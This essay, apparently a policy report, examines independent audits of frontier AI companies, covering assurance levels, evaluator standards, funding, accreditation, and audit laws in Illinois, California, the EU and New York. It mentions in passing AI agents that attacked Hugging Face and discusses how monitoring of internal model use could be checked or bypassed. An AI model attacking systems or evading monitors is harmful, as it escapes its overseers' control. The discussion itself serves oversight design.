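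OpenAI could do much of this without waiting for legislation. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's leadership asking it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could name the evaluators whom employees may contact, list the few subjects that need permission, and provide an approved channel for messages. Employees would hold back if managers could read the messages, but OpenAI would need a record of them to investigate a leak. An outside law firm could therefore keep the messages and open them only when there was specific evidence of a leak.

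## Proposed audit levels and standards for evaluators

Legislators who want to protect employees who confide in approved evaluators need a way to decide which evaluators to approve. They also need to know how much to rely on an evaluator's report, since an "audit" of an AI company can mean three weeks of testing or several years of inspection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a four-level scale for these audits. At the same time, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched a nonprofit institute to promote independent audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

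### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how far people can rely on an audit's conclusion. It does not grade the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond single models because an accurate finding about one system can still mislead people about the company. A company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use a riskier model internally. A small change to a filter can make last month's result wrong. A company with a well-guarded product may also store the model's weights carelessly.

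| Level | Duration | Access | Scope | Deception it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | One system and the decisions about it | None that is deliberate |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff from several departments | One or more systems and wider company practice | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
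| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine any decision | The whole company | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and inspections at short notice | The whole company, including its data centres | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

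Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

They thought the best practice in January 2026 reached AAL-1, and recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. METR's access inside Anthropic since October 2026 goes well beyond AAL-1, while OpenAI's agreements give evaluators deep access on narrow subjects. Neither arrangement fits neatly into one level.

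### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company says that it monitors all internal use of its models. The methods that Brundage and colleagues list for each level suggest what auditors could find out, although they do not work through this example.

At AAL-1, an auditor could compare the company's monitoring policy with its technical documents and interview the managers responsible. If the policy exempted a research team, the claim would be false. If the auditor found no exemption, they could report only that the documents matched the claim for the system examined.

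An AAL-2 auditor could take a random sample of sessions from the company's usage logs and check whether the monitor had processed each one. If the monitor had not processed 1% of sessions, a sample of 300 would include at least one unprocessed session about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if some researchers ran the model on servers that never wrote to those logs, no sample of the logs, however large, would include their sessions. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the logs with a second record, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they traced agents' messages back to the transcripts.

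At AAL-3, compute accounting could supply that second record. The auditor would add up how much time the company's chips spent on each use. If training took 60%, serving customers 30% and monitored internal use 8%, the auditor would have the authority to make the company explain the remaining 2%. In a company with 100,000 chips, that 2% equals 2,000 chips running full time. This method fails if the company has falsified its records or left some chips off the list.

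An AAL-4 auditor could confirm the claim without trusting those records, even if the company was trying to cheat, unless it used a method nobody had thought of. The hardware would produce signed evidence of what it had run, several independent teams would inspect the data centres, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden chips. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today.

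The levels combine time, access and scope, which do not always increase together. The pilot by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but the evaluators could read internal code and found a gap in the monitoring that an auditor limited to queries and a few documents would probably have missed. An audit report should therefore state the auditor's access and methods as well as the level.

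### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, sets minimum working conditions for an independent evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main requirements, and SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it meets each part:

- Access and resources. Evaluators need at least the freedom to put their own questions to the model, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. SecureBio asks for a model close to the version the company will release and for one without safety filters. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.
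- Conflicts of interest. SecureBio sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment, and discloses whether it did. It accepts no payment that depends on the result and gives no AI developer control over its work.
- Autonomy. The evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. The company sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
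- Transparency. SecureBio discloses which tests it ran, with what settings and results, which versions of the model it had and for how long.
- Sensitive information. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property. Companies may not remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also keeps a private set of test questions and compares the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A much lower score on the private set would suggest that the model had seen the other questions in training.

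AEF-1 binds evaluators but not the companies they evaluate. When OpenAI gave SecureBio less time with its Astra model than agreed, the standard could not require OpenAI to provide the remaining time. It could only require SecureBio to tell readers if the lost time mattered.

In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum reported early adoption of AEF-1 and linked to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers from all three on the programme for the forum's launch, so the first adopters were already involved with the group that produced the standard. The letter names no AI company that has promised to work only on AEF-1's terms.

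SecureBio says it follows the AEF-1 standard in every model assessment, but Anthropic must approve anything SecureBio publishes about its current review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio has not necessarily broken its promise, because reviewing a chapter may not count as assessing a model. Even so, the standard will not protect evaluators much if they can set it aside by changing the type of work, so the next version should cover reviews.

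Adan and colleagues have a more basic criticism. AEF-1 assumes an evaluator that can already get models and computing power, as most of the organisations that drafted it could. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access were never more than partly independent. They found a similar pattern in the joint tests by government institutes. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, the language in which the automated graders were least reliable. The published record does not show that the Kenyan researchers ran any model themselves, though Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may not mention everything Kenya did. A government that approved only evaluators that met AEF-1 could shut out people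 who know about dangers the established evaluators overlook, unless it also gave those people model access and computing power.

### Following a framework and having a good one

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and for many companies the obvious choice is their own safety framework, the document that says how they will manage severe risks. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company is following its framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) argues that these reviews can make companies more likely to keep their promises and can reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks are cost, the risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation, though the risk to its reputation is also one reason for a company to follow its framework.

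Homewood and colleagues offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each practical question, such as who conducts the review, what the reviewer may see and what the public learns. A company can therefore start with a limited review, but it could also choose the minimalist option for every question and truthfully say that it had passed an outside review.

A company can comply fully with a weak safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks themselves and gives one of them 25% for its promises about having third parties replicate evaluations. Under that framework, the company will work with outside testers on safeguards if it decides that a release warrants this and good testers are available. The company could decide that no release warrants outside testing, and a compliance reviewer would find no violation.

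Vague promises cause a similar problem. A compliance reviewer would have had to decide how Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research applies to an uncertain estimate before judging whether the company's models had crossed that threshold. Reviewers should therefore be free to report that a rule is too vague to check. A company should not be able to cite a good compliance review to show that its rules are strict enough, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

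### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay its evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture, although the Gujarat experiment showed how badly this can work. Brundage and colleagues would allow company fees at the lower levels but not at AAL-3, and would accept lighter independence rules at AAL-1. Saving the strictest rules for the most important audits makes sense, but an AAL-1 auditor relies most heavily on the company's word. If the company also chooses and pays that auditor, the audit adds little to the company's own statement.

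Charities and private donors can pay instead, which lets METR evaluate companies' models without charge. Koivula and Tlaie call such funding unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also have their own interests. Brundage's institute had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million when it launched, and The Decoder reports that the institute's funders included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. The AI Underwriting Company also employs two of the 2026 paper's authors, and the paper argues that audits would help an insurance market develop.

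Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this contribution would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, even the smallest contribution would buy about ten AAL-2 audits, so a shortage of auditors is more likely than a shortage of money.

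Rotating evaluators would make that shortage worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends rotation, to guard against evaluators becoming too familiar with a company or captured by it. But if only three organisations can assess a company's systems, the company would soon have to return to the first one.

The fund's larger weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. A company that disliked a report could stop contributing, and every evaluator would lose income. A compulsory levy would prevent this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate matters. This is sensible because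 a levy protects evaluators only if the companies have no say in who receives it.

Insurers could have a financial reason to want accurate audits. An insurer that offered lower premiums to audited companies would lose money if the auditors missed serious faults. Koivula and Tlaie use as their model the German association that more than 20 businessmen founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Boilers were numerous and exploded one at a time, so insurers could estimate the risk from experience. But a frontier AI system could harm people in many countries at once, and insurers have little past data from which to set a price. Some already exclude harm from AI. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million also loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so it has no financial reason to care about damage above that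 limit.

Insurers could therefore be useful for common, moderate losses such as data breaches. For catastrophic risks, evaluators would be more independent if a levy funded them and an independent body chose them.

### Who should accredit the evaluators

That body would need a list of competent evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want people in the field to set up an accreditation programme with graded certificates and endorsements for specialities. They also want governments to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board. The nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

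If evaluators accredited one another, they would have the scarce expertise the job requires, but they would also share funders, friendships and blind spots. A government accreditor would be more distant from the field but easier for politicians to influence, as the recent upheaval at the accounting board shows.

Other industries have partly solved the problem of who inspects the accreditor. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists international standards that an AI scheme could draw on, including ones for testing laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies. Accreditation bodies from different countries also review one another under international agreements. An American accreditor of AI evaluators could submit to reviews by its British and Japanese counterparts, whose budgets American officials don't control.

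An accreditor needs to know whether a laboratory's tests work, as well as whether it keeps good records and has no shares in the company it tests. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* describes a planned standard that is not expected to prescribe testing methods in detail, because those methods are changing quickly. Until detailed standards exist, an accreditor could give candidates a mix of normal models and models with planted faults, and publish how many faults each candidate found and how many false alarms it raised. Outsiders could then judge the accreditor by how difficult its exam is. A good score would show only a basic level of skill, since natural faults may be harder to find.

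### What the companies accept

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, supports outside assessment on looser terms than the evaluators want. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outsiders can confirm a developer's tests, check a safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The report recommends such work "where appropriate" and lets the developer decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look.

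In their letter, the evaluators ask for the same access as senior employees and the right to publish. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety process, while the AI Evaluator Forum describes embedded evaluators as a complement to wider outside oversight, including greater public transparency and more access for independent researchers.

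Companies have a good argument for deciding when to bring in outside evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and testing a weak model as thoroughly as a dangerous one would waste their time. But a developer that decides whether its model is dangerous enough to need outside testing is making the judgement that the evaluator was supposed to check. A rule fixed in advance would save evaluators' time without leaving the choice to the company. For example, it could require an outside test whenever a model scores within a stated distance of a danger threshold.

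### The danger of false comfort

Some people object that evaluation is too immature to support audits, and that a favourable report will persuade customers and governments to trust systems that nobody really understands. A lot of evidence supports the first half of this objection. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, has said that capability evaluations are not on track for the role people expect them to play. At a discussion of open questions reported by UK AISI, attendees noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. In July 2026, the AI institutes and offices of ten governments issued guidance for third-party evaluators through their network, NAAIMES. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, which are among the subjects on which evaluators most need guidance.

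Results also go out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system which passed last month may behave differently today, and that the same question can produce different answers even when nothing has changed.

Defenders of audits can reply that without them people must rely on the company's own statements, which rest on the same immature science and receive less scrutiny. Auditors can also make many useful checks that don't depend on that science, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported, followed its release procedure and kept complete logs. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, and want auditors to assume the worst if a company withholds evidence without a good reason. An honest audit can also reduce confidence, as METR's did when it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research.

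This reply is convincing only if people don't trust audited systems too much, because a weak audit can do harm if people treat it like a strong one. If auditors catch 30% of false safety claims and the companies then fix or withdraw those systems, the expected harm from false claims falls by 30%. But if the audits also led people to use the approved systems 43% more, and harm rose in proportion to use, the benefit would disappear (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). If auditors caught 80% of false claims, use would have to reach five times its original level to cancel the benefit.

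One of Brundage and colleagues' two main arguments for audits is that they would encourage investment and wider use of AI, so it matters whether customers understand an audit's limits. They state clearly what each level can't detect, but a customer who reads "independently audited" on a company's website will probably not look that up. They also acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Evaluators would do better to call this work a limited assessment and save the word "audit" for AAL-2 and above, where the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence.

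## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

In 2026, governments began to write outside audits of AI companies into law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already put safety duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an audit. California passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of the most capable models. Six American companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

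| | Illinois | California | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an examination? | The largest developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Developers that signed a code of practice, with exceptions | Six companies, by their own promise |
| Who examines? | A competent third party with no financial ties | Auditors on a state register, some with a further state designation | Qualified outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
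| Who selects and pays? | The company | The company | The company, except for the Commission's own tests | Not specified |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing about the audited company | A summary in some cases | Nothing required |
| Who can object? | The attorney general can sue | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct | Official experts can alert the Commission, and some business customers can complain | Nobody has a formal right |
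| What follows a bad result? | Fines if the company broke the law | Nothing automatic | Demands for changes or withdrawal, and fines | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

### Illinois requires an audit

The Illinois law applies to a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An outside auditor must check each year whether it did so.

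The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but needs no licence. No public body rechecks the auditor's work, and the company may keep the same auditor indefinitely. The law therefore bans the most obvious conflicts of interest but not the one that undermined audits in Gujarat, where auditors depended on the plants they audited for future work.

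Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets from leaks, the company can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. But without notes or copies, an auditor will find it hard to defend a finding that the company later disputes. California will require registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, so a company that wants one audit to satisfy both states will have to relax these restrictions.

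The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. State officials can request the report, but the company may give them a redacted version, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing more of the report than the public can.

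A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Nobody can use a bad audit to block a release. According to Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, lawmakers postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and added a clause barring private citizens from suing.

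Because the company writes the framework, the auditor mostly checks whether the company kept promises it chose for itself. The law also doesn't specify how deep the audit must go, so work at the lowest assurance level might be enough. A separate clause, which could matter more for safety claims, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. When METR told Anthropic that it had miscounted its employee survey, Anthropic agreed to correct the report. Under the Illinois law, a company that ignored such a warning would find it harder to claim good faith.

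### California regulates the auditors

SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that the agency designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove them. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, states that the state must certify these organisations by that date, but the statute sets the deadline only for the rules and criteria.

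The law does not require any company to hire a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a voluntary framework. A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Each year, the verifier must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it need not report what it found at any company.

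Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave companies a strong reason to take part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a version in which certification would have been a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. The enacted law has neither provision. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

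I think the legislature was right to drop the legal defence. If a certificate could defeat a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars, companies would pay a lot for one that was easy to get, and the people harmed would bear the losses from the verifier's mistakes. But without the defence, companies have little reason to hire a verifier unless customers, insurers or another state's law require it.

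AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), starting January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls companies need to comply with California law. They may not audit systems they helped build, or assign staff who worked for the audited company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with that company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

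The registered auditor gives its report to the audited company, which need not publish it. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess, whether for lack of access or another reason. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to contest the decision. But outsiders who never see the report are unlikely to notice a bad audit. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules instead of several of these requirements.

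Registration doesn't certify an auditor's skill. Auditors describe their own services and methods, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse them. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Illinois will thus require audits but will not approve the auditors. Audits will be voluntary in California, although the state will approve auditors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the California laws as groundwork for later requirements.

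### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act lets the developer do its own testing, but a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 goes further. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

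Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

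Under the first exception, scarce evaluators don't have to retest minor updates, but the company itself judges whether its new model is similar enough. It must justify the decision in a confidential report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The code also covers research on models after their release. Signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, including to a version of the model with few safeguards, and should not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024.

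Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models. It can demand documents from the developer. If the documents are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which can include source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in court.

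The Commission can therefore do something like a back-check by sending its own experts to repeat the work of an evaluator the company picked. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt this by formally alerting the Commission to a risk. Businesses that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. Neither the American laws nor the accord provides for this kind of repeat evaluation.

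The EU system also has gaps. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The public may see only a summary of a company's report, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether the Commission acted on a warning. The EU's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Illinois explicitly covers internal use, and a developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months.

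### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and created no legal duty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a single page with four layers of control:

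- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

Much of this resembles the arrangement for company accounts after Enron. The board committee lets an outside evaluator report bad news without going through managers who would prefer not to hear it, which the Illinois law does not guarantee. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the committee responsible for hiring the auditor, whereas the accord does not specify who hires the evaluator. The accord also does not define independence or promise that anything will be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no common testing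 method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet to set standards.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

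### The federal bill and the FTC

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already proposed compulsory audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their June 4 draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit twice a year. CAISI, the government's testing institute, would certify the private organisations that carried out the audits.

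The lawmakers then split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would base companies' duties on their size. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

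In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the pieces for a vote in December. Like the AI whistleblower bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January.

The June package would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Illinois lawmakers prepared for a federal system by letting companies comply with a federal law instead of the state's if the federal audit rules are at least as strict. A weaker federal law that overrode state rules could remove the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

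The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can examine AI companies under existing law. Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel documents and testimony and act against a company whose safety claims deceive consumers. Its investigations are normally confidential, so the public learns little until the agency brings a case or closes the matter.

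FTC cases often end in settlements that require outside assessments, with mixed results. Under a 2012 settlement, Facebook had to hire an independent assessor to review its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for a period ending in February 2017, during which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. A new settlement in 2019 let the FTC approve and remove the assessor and required the assessor to rely less on management's own statements. Illinois lawmakers could have copied both changes.

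### Regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act draws on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments find it hard to write detailed rules for a fast-changing technology, and companies that regulate themselves have the wrong incentives. Hadfield and Clark suggest dividing the work as follows:

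1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods would achieve this.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the government's target.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

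In this scheme, elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists work out how to test for it. Private regulators could also pay enough to hire those specialists, and could change their methods without a new law. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act would set one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leave the methods to licensed verifiers.

Verifiers may compete by being lenient, as rating agencies did when banks shopped for the best rating. Europe has had this problem with medical devices, where makers of riskier products choose and pay a private body to approve them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality controls. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and *The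 Daily Telegraph* found approval bodies willing to pass a fictitious hip implant with serious flaws.

Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger and rely on the government to police the private regulators. The threat of losing a licence deters bad work only if the government is likely enough to notice it. Suppose leniency would bring a verifier an extra $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $50 million in future profits. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year. If the government learns of bad work only when a disaster happens, and a lenient verifier's clients cause one every 50 years on average, that chance is about 2%, so the expected loss is $1 million a year, compared with the $5 million gain.

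Now suppose the government re-examines a random fifth of the verifier's clients each year, and its inspectors recognise leniency three times out of four when they examine a lenient case. A verifier that has been lenient with one client then has a 15% chance of losing its licence. Its expected loss rises to $7.5 million, so leniency no longer pays. These figures are invented, but they suggest that regular back-checks matter more for catastrophic risks than for common accidents, which soon reveal a careless verifier. European lawmakers took a similar view in 2017 and required the bodies that approve medical devices to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least every five years.

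Another remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own verifiers, as Gujarat did with its auditors and Senator Franken proposed for credit ratings. Verifiers would compete less on price, but price should matter little to companies that spend billions of dollars training models. Making verifiers liable for negligent work would, like insurance, help mainly with moderate losses, since a verifier cannot pay for damage much larger than its assets.

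### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The employer chooses the auditor, but must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

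The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If the software selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software.

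In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law by publishing no audit. The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer without a published audit might use no such software, might believe the law did not apply, or might be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders could not tell which.

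In December 2025, the New York state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring software. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

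The comptroller mainly blamed the department's decision to wait for complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision or that an audit should exist, so they don't know they have grounds to complain. The department also lacked technical expertise and made little use of the city's technology office. Because employers were unlikely to be caught, fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation gave them little reason to comply. An employer with a poor impact ratio also had a reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

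Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Its law applies to companies based on how much computing power they used and how much money they made. Companies cannot easily dispute those figures, so they will have less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. From 2027, covered companies must register with the state and pay its costs. The state will publish a list of them, so anyone will be able to see whose audit is missing. With only a handful of companies to watch, officials won't have to wait for complaints.

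The comptroller's result suggests that those officials may still overlook problems. Two public bodies examined the same 32 companies, and one found at least 17 times as many possible violations as the other. The Illinois attorney general could guard against this by having a second team with technical expertise re-examine a few audits each year, but that team would need to see more than the redacted reports.
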